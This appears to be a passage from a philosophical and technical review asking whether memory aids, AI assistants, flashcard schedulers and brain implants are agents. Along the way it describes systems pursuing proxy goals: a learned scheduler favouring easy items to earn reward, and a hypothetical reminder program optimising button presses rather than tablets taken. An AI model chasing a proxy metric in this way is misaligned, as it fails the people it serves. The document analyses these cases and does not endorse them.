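The paper also tests MEG on a simulated grid with a cliff, where a system has to reach a goal region. The best policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square, 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. Broadly, success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed. If a woman hardly ever forgets her tablets, her taking them is weak evidence that a reminder program is trying to help. When the method instead searched for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour on the grid, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the system always headed for the nearest squares, which a narrower goal described better.

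*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that MEG models a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A reminder program and its user could respond to each other in a similar way. The user might ignore reminders because there are so many, while the program sends more because she ignores them.

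Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*: earlier measures confuse goal-directedness with ability. They measure how fully a system uses its abilities by dividing its improvement over acting at random by the improvement its abilities would allow. Suppose reminders at random times lead to 40 tablets being taken in a hundred days, a program achieves 60, and it could have achieved 80. Its goal-directedness is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. If 60 was the best it could do, the figure is 1.

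Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, the kind of system behind AI assistants, in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, and it needed several measurements because they were inaccurate. The researchers estimated what each model could achieve from how well it measured blocks when that was its only task. Most models fell short of this estimate, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. A model might also fall short because it lacks the ability to combine several steps. These models are now old, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current assistants.

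Behaviour can also mislead if a system is mistaken about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a language model's internal activity as it moved through a grid towards a goal. They trained other programs, called probes, to work out from this activity where the model represented itself and the goal as being. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is useful evidence that behaviour alone doesn't provide, because a move that looks wrong on the real grid may make sense on an inaccurate map.

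In their behavioural tests, the model reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs, so a test that measured only success would have shown almost nothing wrong.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* casts more doubt on finding goals by looking inside a model. It describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, in which a classifier could not identify from a network's parameters which task the network had learned. The two results are compatible, because Arghal and colleagues examined one model's activity while it was working and looked for a map and a plan rather than a general sign of a goal.

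### Systems that have stopped learning

A language model learns during training, and its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. On Kenton and colleagues' account, a finished AI assistant therefore seems to resemble the two-week program in its third week. The assistant adapts only in the sense that different training would have produced a different assistant. Someone might object that this attributes to the training process something the assistant is doing now.

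In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adapt the causal definition into what they call functional agency, which has three conditions. A system must act towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adjust its behaviour when that relation changes. They treat each condition as a matter of degree. They say a language model adapts to its context because it changes its responses during a conversation, without any change to its parameters. For example, if a user tells an assistant that she ignores evening reminders, it may suggest morning ones. If it saves her remark and reads it again next month, its memory allows it to adapt across conversations.

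The assistant learns from her remark what its reminders achieve, which a thermostat cannot learn from its input. A thermostat receives only the temperature, and no temperature reading could show that the heater now cools the room. A critic could still say that the assistant, like a thermostat in a colder room, follows one fixed policy and merely has a new input. But we could also describe the two-week program as a fixed rule that takes a record of her tablets as its input. Kenton and colleagues model a learning program by letting its present policy depend on its earlier choices and their results, and it seems we could model the assistant in the same way. Only testing can show whether a particular assistant acts on what it has stored.

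Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat from functional agency, whereas Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent by taking its designers into account. Miehling and colleagues also rate language models below self-driving cars in one respect, because they think a language model has learned only which responses tend to go with which prompts, while the car has a model of what steering and braking will do. The two-week program would qualify as a functional agent to a very small degree, since its only information about outcomes is two weekly totals.

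Functional agency concerns how a system chooses the means to a goal. Miehling and colleagues distinguish it from the stronger condition that a system generates its own goals. The two-week program can learn that morning reminders work better, but no result could change its goal of getting the tablets taken.

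## Agents as beings with goals of their own

Several philosophers think an agent must have goals of its own. The makers of the two-week reminder program decided what it is for, so on this view it isn't an agent, however well it adapts. If these philosophers are right, no present memory aid is an agent. They disagree about what makes a goal a system's own. Some say the system must need to achieve the goal to go on existing, as a living thing needs to find food. Others say the system must act on an intention.

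### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, object that most earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, rely on words such as "sensing" and "action" without explaining them. They begin with a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. From this they draw three conditions that they think are together sufficient for minimal agency.

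One condition is individuality, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp count as a single "workplace" only because it suits us to group them. The parts of a clock hold together, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on the people who use it to tell the time. A living cell sets its own boundary by making and repairing its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that people give an artifact its identity, whereas an organism's identity is its own.

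They add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This is some reason to think that some things draw their own boundaries, contrary to Abel and colleagues' claim that an agent's boundary depends on an observer's choice, but it doesn't show that every agent must.

A further condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is a source of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird spends hardly any and is still flying somewhere. They also considered statistical measures of which side influences the other. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. The difference is that the diver's own muscles took her from standing to falling. So they conclude that an agent sometimes changes the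 terms on which it and its environment affect each other. In a simplified form, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment, they write:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, how each side changes depends on both, so neither is special. In the third, only the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions under which the first two equations hold, such as whether the diver has ground under her feet. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state, so this asymmetry still depends partly on the observer.

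The remaining condition is normativity, which means that the system must act by norms of its own that it can fail to meet. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the person's own body, but it isn't her action because she isn't trying to achieve anything by it. Of the five cases Barandiaran and colleagues compare, only the bacterium is an agent.

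| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Serves a norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium that fails to find food dies because it can't sustain the chemical reactions that rebuild it. Barandiaran and colleagues take this to mean that the bacterium ought to do some things for its own sake, whatever an observer might want from it. An alarm that rings two hours late isn't harmed, though its owner may miss her train. The alarm produces the sound itself, so it is arguably a source of activity. But it doesn't make or repair itself, and it failed to meet its owner's standard rather than one of its own.

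A reminder program meets the condition of being the source of the reminder, but the norm belongs to the user, whose health suffers if she misses a tablet. She is in the kitten's position, except that the kitten's mother is an agent and the program is not. On this account, no agent does the reminding, unless we trace it back to the user's decision to install the program.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. A system therefore doesn't qualify just because failure would end it. Suppose a company deletes any reminder program whose users stop paying. Failure would end the program, but the program wouldn't meet the full definition, because its code doesn't run down when it stops being useful. The company is closer to meeting it, since its staff earn the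 money that pays their wages.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't think agents have to be alive, or that everything an agent does has to help it survive. They suggest that habits, for example, might sustain one another as chemical reactions do in a cell, and that robots could be used to explore this. But they say a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a function its designers told it to maximise, is not a model of an agent.

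Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, report the biologist Michael Levin's suggestion that even memories can be agents. A traumatic memory, for example, can maintain itself in the brain despite the person's attempts to suppress it. If Levin is right, a woman's memory of an accident could be an agent even though the program that reminds her to take her tablets is not. Adlam and colleagues find this broad notion of agency illuminating in biology but far from the agency people show when they deliberate.

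Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* finds an ambiguity in how enactivists define value and normativity. One difficulty is that a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks a flame ought to burn. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a flame doesn't regulate its supply of wax. A thermostat regulates temperature, though not for its own benefit. It isn't obvious why self-maintenance and regulation should produce a norm together when neither does alone.

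*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models and concludes that they are not autonomous agents. A language model is not the product of its own activity, generates no goals or norms, and is not the sustained source of its interactions. The paper calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and says that a model's activity doesn't directly affect the model itself. That is less clearly true of an assistant with a memory, because what it saves in one conversation changes what it does in the next. But the saved notes don't keep the assistant in existence, so memory alone wouldn't satisfy the individuality condition.

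### Acting for a reason

An older tradition defines action by what goes on in the agent's mind. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) explain in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that, on the standard theory, mental states such as beliefs and desires drive an action, and reasons guide it. A secretary reminds her employer of a meeting because she believes he will forget it and wants him to be there. An alarm's ringing can be explained by its causes, but the only reasons involved are those of the person who set it.

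In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) gives five conditions for an action. The agent must have certain mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". There must be an outward, bodily event. The mental states must cause the event, the event must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can benefit or suffer from it. Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except having the mental states. When a reminder program makes a phone buzz, for instance, a change inside the program causes the buzz, which may help the user or wake her baby.

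Johnson puts most weight on the intending. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both think Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and can reach a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, even though they have the same beliefs and desires about her. According to Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. She admits that this is somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

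Someone might reply that some computer systems are also unpredictable in a way that resembles freedom. Johnson answers that we can't know whether a computer's freedom from strict determination would be like a person's in the way that matters. That may be so, but it supports only the conclusion that we can't tell whether computers can be moral agents, whereas Johnson concludes that they "can never be" moral agents.

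Johnson doesn't conclude that computers are morally neutral. Designers build a computer system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and she calls this readiness a kind of intentionality, which the system keeps after the designers have gone. A landmine has this kind of intentionality too. If a child steps on one years after a war, neither the designer nor the soldier who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that learns to break into other people's computers by methods its designer can't foresee. The program learns as its designer programmed it to, so the designer, the program and the user act together.

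West's view that only a person can be the agent has difficulty with the case where a program, not its user, connects an old note with what she is writing. Johnson's account helps here. On that account, the user, the program and its designers all contribute to the action, but the program is not an actor by itself.

Johnson's conclusion is about moral agents, and something might be a simpler kind of agent without being a moral one. But her condition about mental states applies to action in general, and she links it to a tradition in which animals don't act freely either. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) criticises philosophers for taking human agency as the standard, because this excludes most animals as well as machines. It still keeps the traditional idea that an agent is a system that things can be "up to", and treats having agency as different in kind from merely having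 some agent-like qualities.

### Harari, Margaryan and Rehak on AI

In an interview on *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", arguing that it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes and rejects this claim. She holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. Because people use AI to reach their own goals, she considers it an advanced tool.

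Harari's test is what a system can do without help, while Margaryan also asks whose purposes it serves. A program that chooses when to remind its user could pass Harari's test, at least for making decisions, while serving a purpose that somebody else gave it.

Margaryan asserts without argument that machines lack these abilities, and forethought is a doubtful example. Wissuchek and Zschech describe AI systems that can take a goal such as managing a meeting and divide it into smaller tasks, including scheduling the participants, setting an agenda and following up afterwards. This at least looks like forethought from the outside. Margaryan's claim about purposes is stronger, since a user initially set the goal. She also argues that treating AI as a tool keeps people in control of it, but this is a reason to build tools and doesn't show that every AI system is one.

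In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues more directly from the origin of the goal. He says agency requires one's own intention, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise and a moment of conscious decision. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and any variation in their output comes from randomness that developers deliberately built in. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its manufacturer or operator corrects it, which Rehak takes as further evidence that it is a tool.

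The point about correction is weak, because employers correct their staff and owners retrain their dogs. His denial that AI systems have internal representations is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, whose probes recovered a rough map of the grid from a language model's activity. His claim about intentions doesn't depend on either point.

### Evolution and upbringing

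Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that machines may choose their actions, but argues that they are not morally responsible because their designers have already determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices. If a goal that comes from someone else can't be one's own, a similar argument would show that machines aren't agents.

One reply is that people's goals come from elsewhere too. Nobody chooses to feel hunger, which evolved. If parents teach a girl to ring her grandmother on Sundays and she still does it at thirty, she is the one acting, not her parents. Franklin and Graesser accepted this parallel when they said that an agent's agenda could come from either evolution or a designer.

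Evolution has no purposes, so a defender of the argument could say that it doesn't set goals as a designer does. That reply doesn't cover upbringing, because the girl's parents knew what they wanted. Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer. They accept that social norms can begin outside an individual, but say that she internalises them, acts on them, and succeeds or fails in a way that affects her. The granddaughter who forgets to ring feels guilty, while nothing comparable happens to an alarm.

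This answer seems right, but it means that an outside origin isn't enough to disqualify a goal. The origin matters less than what the goal has become for the individual. Barandiaran and colleagues also think that scientists can make very simple artificial cells. Suppose a laboratory designed one to swim towards spilt oil and live on it. Its makers would have chosen its goal, but the cell would need the oil to survive, and it would be an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

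Other demanding accounts don't mention origins. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the best. They assume the agent has some fixed set of values. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) likewise defines agency by the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, and allows that artificial systems could have it.

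### Learning from outcomes

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the way a system learns can make it an agent. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards, which may come long after the actions that earned them. Both kinds of program learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which was the philosopher Fred Dretske's test for agency. But Butlin thinks only the reinforcement learner is an agent, because it learns to use the effects of its outputs on what happens next, while a supervised learner merely learns to produce better outputs for individual inputs.

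Suppose a woman is watching a film when she is due to take a tablet. If a program reminds her now, she takes the tablet but is annoyed and mutes the program, so she forgets her tablets on the next two nights. If it stays quiet, she misses tonight's tablet but takes the next two when reminded. Reminding her now therefore means she takes one more tablet tonight but one fewer over the three nights. A program that learns from the three-night total can learn to stay quiet, even though staying quiet does no good in itself. In Butlin's terms, such a program is sensitive to the instrumental value of its actions.

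In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that we may reasonably describe some reinforcement learners as acting for reasons. These systems use a model of their environment to search ahead. A program of this kind would represent that a reminder leads to muting and that muting leads to missed tablets, and would compare the total expected reward of each option before choosing. Butlin argues that such a system acts on facts that count in favour of its choice, given its goal.

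Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, agrees about agency but disagrees about reasons. He describes agency along five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality), and a system can score well on some and badly on others. He counts the ability to search ahead as a high level of goal-directedness. For intentionality he proposes a higher standard, which requires a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The film program could plan its silence yet fall short of this standard if it couldn't evaluate whether tablets are worth taking.

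On Dung's account, a being with inborn goals can still be highly autonomous. Cats are, because they learn and acquire preferences they weren't born with. To be highly autonomous, an artificial system needs enough flexibility to develop goals its designer didn't intend. The film program might come to avoid being muted in many situations, and this would seem to count as such a goal, because Dung uses "goal" here in Dennett's undemanding sense. A critic could object that the program avoids muting only for the sake of the tablets, but many of people's goals, such as earning money, also begin as means to something else.

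Most reminders score low on Dung's efficacy dimension. A system that only presents information for a person to act on lacks even minimal efficacy, whereas an assistant that changes a calendar has some. This seems harsh on reminders, as Franklin and Graesser's similar condition did. The harshness matters less than it would if efficacy were Dung's only test, because a low score on one dimension doesn't settle whether a system is an agent.

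### What each side must show

People's goals also come from outside, so those who deny that memory aids have their own goals must name some other difference and explain why agency depends on it. A designer's intention isn't enough, because breeders intended sheepdogs to want to herd sheep, and a sheepdog rounding up a flock is still an agent. Requiring the ability to reflect on one's goals would exclude most animals. Having something to lose is a more promising difference, since it separates the bacterium and the granddaughter from the alarm. But anyone who relies on this difference has to explain why a system with nothing to lose couldn't act, not just why its failures wouldn't matter to it.

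Those who think a memory aid could have its own goal must show that the goal guides the system and doesn't just describe what its makers wanted. The clearest evidence would be a case where the system's goal differs from what its makers wanted. Suppose the user presses a button to report each tablet, and a program that learns from these reports starts to interrupt her at work because she then presses the button without taking anything. Neither the user nor the designers wanted this, so the program isn't just carrying out their intentions. Johnson could reply that the designers took a risk when they made a program that learns, but that concerns who is responsible for the result, not whose goal it was.

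Even then, the goal might not belong to the program or to anyone else, just as nobody has the goal of a river's reaching the sea. Unlike the river, the program adapts its methods to achieve the goal, and for Butlin that kind of learning is enough for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the program still has no stake in how many times she presses the button.

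## Where the goal sits in reminder schedulers and brain implants

Butlin would count a program that learns how to achieve its goal as an agent, but Barandiaran and colleagues would not. The reminder programs that illustrate their disagreement are imaginary, but real memory aids also adjust themselves to different degrees. A program that schedules flashcard reviews may follow a fixed rule, predict forgetting from past data, or learn by trial and error when to show each card. Some experimental brain implants decide from moment to moment whether to stimulate the brain. For each system, we can ask what it senses, what it changes, what it optimises, and who chose that goal.

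### A fixed rule

People remember more when they spread their practice over several days than when they cram. *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (Settles and Meeder, 2016) describes how Hermann Ebbinghaus tested himself on nonsense syllables in the nineteenth century and did about as well with half the practice when he spread it over three days. A scheduling program is meant to exploit this effect by choosing the gaps between practice sessions.

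Piotr Wozniak wrote the first SuperMemo program in December 1987 and used it to learn English vocabulary. Wozniak (1990) sets out its rule, SM-2, in *Application of a computer to improve the results obtained*. The learner reviews a new card after one day and again six days later. From then on, the program multiplies the last interval by the card's easiness factor, which starts at 2.5. At that value, the next three intervals are 15 days (6 × 2.5), 38 days (rounded up from 37.5) and 95 days.

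These intervals assume that the factor stays at 2.5. After each review the learner grades her own answer from 0, a complete blank, to 5, a perfect response. If q is the grade and EF the easiness factor, the program calculates

new EF = EF + 0.1 − (5 − q) × (0.08 + (5 − q) × 0.02)

A grade of 5 adds 0.1 to a card's factor, a 4 changes nothing, and a 3 subtracts 0.14. If the learner struggles with a card after the 15-day gap and gives herself a 3, its factor falls to 2.36 and she sees it again in 36 days instead of 38. Any grade below 3 sends the card back to a one-day interval. The factor can't fall below 1.3, because Wozniak found that cards with lower factors came up annoyingly often and were nearly always badly written.

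He arrived at this by trial and error. In his first year with SM-2 he memorised 10,255 items, studying for 41 minutes a day, and his overall retention was 89.3 per cent. This is one enthusiast's record of himself, so it is weak evidence of how other learners would do, but it shows that a few lines of arithmetic can support a great deal of learning.

SM-2 doesn't optimise anything while it runs. Schill (2026) points out in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* that it never predicts whether the learner will remember a card. Wozniak chose the numbers to help him remember as much as possible for the time he spent, but the rule itself contains only grades and intervals.

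A program that does contain a target for recall could produce the same intervals. Schill describes a model, proposed by Wozniak and two colleagues in 1995, in which the chance of recall t days after a review is R = e^(−t/s). Here s is the stability of the memory, and each review multiplies it by the easiness factor. Suppose a program uses this model and shows a card whenever R has fallen to 90 per cent, which happens when t is about 0.105 × s. If the factor is 2.5, each review multiplies both s and the interval by 2.5. Apart from the opening intervals, which Wozniak fixed by hand, this program and SM-2 could show a card on exactly the same days. So we can't tell from the dates whether a program has a target for recall or only a number to multiply by.

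### A fitted model

Wozniak's company later moved from fixed rules to models fitted to data. According to SuperMemo's history of its algorithms, the 1991 version was the first to fit forgetting curves to records of what its users had remembered. Settles and Meeder did the same on a much larger scale for Duolingo, a language-learning app.

Their method, half-life regression, also starts from a forgetting curve. The chance p of recalling a word is

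p = 2^(−Δ/h)

where Δ is the time since the learner last practised the word and h is its half-life, the time after which she has an even chance of recalling it. The half-life in turn depends on her history with the word. The program multiplies each item in that history by a weight, adds the results, and raises 2 to the power of the total.

The Leitner system, an older method for paper flashcards, is a special case. The learner sorts cards into boxes for review after one day, two days, four days and so on, moving a card up a box when she gets it right and down when she gets it wrong. Settles and Meeder show that this amounts to a weight of 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one. A word with four right answers and one wrong has a half-life of 2^(4 − 1) = 8 days, so her chance of recalling it is 50 per cent after eight days and 25 per cent after sixteen.

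Half-life regression learns from data the weights that Leitner picked by hand. Settles and Meeder used two weeks of Duolingo's logs, which held 12.9 million records of a student practising a word. Each record includes the share of attempts the student got right, the time since her last practice and her earlier results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual recall, plus a similar term for the half-life and a penalty for large weights. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

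On records held back from training, the fitted model's predictions were off by 0.128 on average and the Leitner system's by 0.235. The Leitner system did worse than always predicting the average recall rate, which would have given an error of 0.175. But it was slightly better at ranking words the student would get right above words she would get wrong, which mattered because Duolingo used such a ranking to choose words for practice.

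The training optimizes for accurate predictions rather than better memory. Duolingo used the predictions to rank words and fill a "strength meter" for each skill, but left students to decide whether to practise. When the company tested the method on its users, it measured how many came back the next day, not prediction accuracy or memory.

In the first trial, with just under a million students, the share who returned to practise was 7.3 per cent lower with the fitted model than with the Leitner system. Settles and Meeder took this as a good sign, partly because students had said they were practising "just to keep the tree gold", meaning to keep their meters full. Some students later complained that certain words faded however often they practised them. The researchers traced this to the weights for individual words and removed those weights in a second trial, with 3.3 million students. The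 share who returned each day rose by 12.0 per cent for any activity and by 9.5 per cent for practice. This time the researchers counted the increase in practice as an improvement. Neither trial measured whether students remembered more words.

So the training had one goal, the company judged the result by another, and most students presumably wanted to learn a language. The meters also gave some students a new goal. On Butlin's account, the fitted model is not an agent because its learning is supervised.

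Schill identifies a related weakness in models of this kind. The records cover only the intervals that earlier schedulers set. If nearly every learner saw a card again within twenty days, the data are of little use for predicting recall after sixty, and testing on more of the same data won't reveal the problem. Schill's remedy is a simple model in which every term is justified. His has 7 weights, compared with 34 in FSRS-7, the leading open model, and predicts recall almost as well on a public set of 10,000 learners' records.

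He then uses the model to plan. For each possible interval, the program works out

value of waiting t days = recall over those days + γ^t × [R(t) × V(pass) + (1 − R(t)) × V(fail) − λ]

Here V(pass) and V(fail) are the values of the card's condition after a right or a wrong answer, λ is the penalty for each review, and γ makes later benefits count for less. The program chooses the interval with the highest value. It looks ahead in much the way that Butlin thinks could amount to acting for reasons, although his argument concerns systems that also learn from rewards. Someone still has to set λ. If she raises it, the best intervals get longer, but she can't use the calculation to work out how much her time is worth.

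### A learned policy

A scheduler can also learn its timing from rewards. *DAS3H* (2019), a paper on scheduling practice, describes how Reddy, Levine and Dragan treated reviewing as a decision problem in which the program cannot directly observe what the learner remembers. They solved it approximately with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on rewards. *DAS3H* lists this among approaches that don't rely on a model of memory, while Schill says that reinforcement learning needs one. The two descriptions seem to apply to different stages. Once trained, the program can choose the next card directly from the learner's answers, but it usually trains on simulated learners, which are models of memory.

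*Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Upadhyay, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) treats a learning platform as the agent, the student as its environment, and what the student recalls in a test some time after she has finished studying as the reward. The platform's network takes in the time and result of every review. It outputs a rate, which determines how soon the next review is likely to come, and a probability for each item the platform could show.

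At first the network's choices are more or less arbitrary. The researchers run a batch of simulated study periods, test each simulated student, and adjust the network to make the choices that preceded high scores more likely. If one student recalls eight words out of ten and another recalls four, the first student's schedule has twice the influence on the adjustment. The researchers repeat this many times, with a penalty for frequent reviews so that the policy can't succeed by asking about everything constantly.

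They compared the learned policy with reviews at a constant rate and with a method called MEMORIZE. Its designers, Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2017), proved in *Optimizing Human Learning* that, for two well-known models of memory, the best schedule depends on the current chance of recall, and MEMORIZE uses that result to pick review times. Although only MEMORIZE had full access to the rules by which the simulated students forgot, the learned policy's students did much better in the test with about the same number of reviews.

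The learned policy won partly because it was trained for recall at the test, which is what the researchers measured, while MEMORIZE aims at high average recall over the whole period. This makes the comparison less impressive than it sounds. The students were also all simulated, using a model fitted to Duolingo's data, because the researchers couldn't experiment on a real platform. Schill notes that the field has no live trials comparing the best current schedulers.

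The policy learned to spread reviews evenly over the study period, whereas MEMORIZE made students work hardest at the start. It also concentrated on the easier items, which may have earned it more reward. Suppose ten reviews would raise a student's chance of recalling a hard word from 10 to 20 per cent, but her chance of recalling an easy one from 50 to 80 per cent. A policy rewarded for the number of words recalled will use the reviews on the easy word. Nobody had programmed the policy to neglect hard words, and a student who needed them for her job might object.

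| Scheduler | What it senses | What it changes | What it optimises | Who chose that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2 | The learner's grade for her own answer | The date of the next review | Nothing while it runs | Wozniak, who tuned the rule by trial and error |
| Half-life regression | Right and wrong answers, and the time between them | Strength meters and the order of words for practice | Accuracy in predicting recall, during training | Settles and Meeder, for Duolingo |
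| Policy of Upadhyay and colleagues | The time and result of each simulated review | When to review, and which item | Recall in a later test, during training | The researchers, who set the reward |

All three schedulers respond to the learner, but they would behave differently if reviewing did harm. Some students might get so bored with a card they see often that they stop trying and get it wrong. SM-2 would show them the card again the day after each wrong answer, which would bore them further. Half-life regression, fitted to data from such students, could estimate that their half-lives get shorter with practice. But Duolingo's program would then rank the card as weak and recommend more practice, even though the model had correctly predicted the harm. If the simulated students in Upadhyay and colleagues' training behaved this way, leaving the card alone would earn more reward, and the policy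 would tend to learn to do that.

The process that trains the learned policy therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency. The finished policy has a weaker claim to agency. It still responds to each student's answers, but it might well make the same mistake as SM-2 if real students got bored and the simulated ones never had.

### Implants that time their own stimulation

An implant can affect memory without the person reading or hearing anything. Earlier experiments mostly used open-loop stimulation, which follows a fixed schedule, and the results were inconsistent. A closed-loop system times stimulation based on the brain's current activity.

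*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) tested such a system in 25 patients with epilepsy who already had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The patients studied lists of twelve nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many nouns as they could.

The system only recorded brain activity for at least three sessions. The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each patient, a program that used brain activity while the patient studied a word to estimate how likely the patient was to recall it later. In later sessions, the system stimulated the brain for half a second whenever the estimate fell below 0.5. On other lists, the classifier made estimates but the system did not stimulate the brain, so the researchers could compare stimulated words with unstimulated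 words that had similarly low estimates.

The classifiers were slightly better than chance. Given one word that a patient recalled and one that she forgot, they scored the recalled word higher 61 per cent of the time. With stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, the odds of recalling a stimulated word were 1.18 times those for a matched word without stimulation (P = 0.04). This was a relative increase of 15 per cent in the probability of recall. These patients had recalled about 26 per cent of the words in the recording sessions, so an increase of that size would mean recalling roughly 30 words in a hundred instead of 26. With stimulation elsewhere, recall was slightly but not significantly worse.

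Ezzyat and colleagues conclude that stimulation can reliably help if it comes at moments of poor memory. Their comparisons support the choice of site better than the choice of moment, because they didn't compare the system with stimulation of the same site at random times. The review *Neuroprosthetics* says their method improved recall more consistently than open-loop stimulation had, but this compares separate experiments, many of which stimulated other parts of the brain.

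The system senses electrical activity across the brain and changes it at one site. The researchers optimised the classifier to predict recall, then set the threshold and the length of each pulse themselves. The system receives no feedback on whether the stimulation works. It still satisfies most of Franklin and Graesser's definition, since it runs without anyone directing each step and slightly alters what it senses next. After stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, the classifier's estimate moved about 0.01 further in the favourable direction than it did without stimulation.

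The trial also came close to the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues describe. The same system operated in brains where stimulation seemed to help and in brains where it didn't, and it stimulated during 52 per cent of words in one group and 50 per cent in the other. The results of its actions did not affect its policy. The researchers intended this, because a system that changed its rule halfway through would have spoiled the comparison, but it means the implant fails a test that a program as simple as the two-week reminder passes during its own trial.

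Later work has concentrated on where to stimulate. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that stimulating the lateral temporal cortex improved memory when the site was near white matter, the fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Memory improved most when the site also had strong links with the brain's memory network. The more recent *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* also relates the effects on memory to each site's connections. If an electrode's location matters this much, a good deal of an implant's success depends on a decision the implant doesn't make.

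Another kind of implant is meant to supply the signal that a damaged part of the brain would have produced. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines a hippocampal memory prosthesis as a closed-loop system that bypasses damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. The prosthesis records from an area called CA3, uses a mathematical model to predict how the next area, CA1, would normally respond, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern, whereas ordinary stimulators deliver the same pulses each time.

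Robert Hampson and his colleagues developed this approach over many years. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* reports that the model has restored and enhanced memory processing in rodents, monkeys and people. In the human task, according to the review *Delaying memory decline*, patients looked at a sample and had to pick it out again after a delay, and the system stimulated CA1 while they looked at the sample. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to features and categories of what people see. But *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes memory implants as "largely exploratory", because nobody fully understands how human memory works.

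The goal is even harder to find in this prosthesis than in Ezzyat and colleagues' system. Its model represents how one group of cells responds to another, and contains no estimate of whether the patient will remember. If the prosthesis works perfectly, it does what healthy CA1 cells do, and we don't usually say those cells have a goal of remembering. Clark and Chalmers would readily count the prosthesis as part of the patient's mind, in which case both the remembering and the goal of remembering would be hers.

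### Improvement without an agent

A memory aid can make a large difference to what people remember without being anything like an agent. The method of loci, for example, uses no device at all, yet Ondřej found that it had a large advantage over plain repetition, though the evidence was weak.

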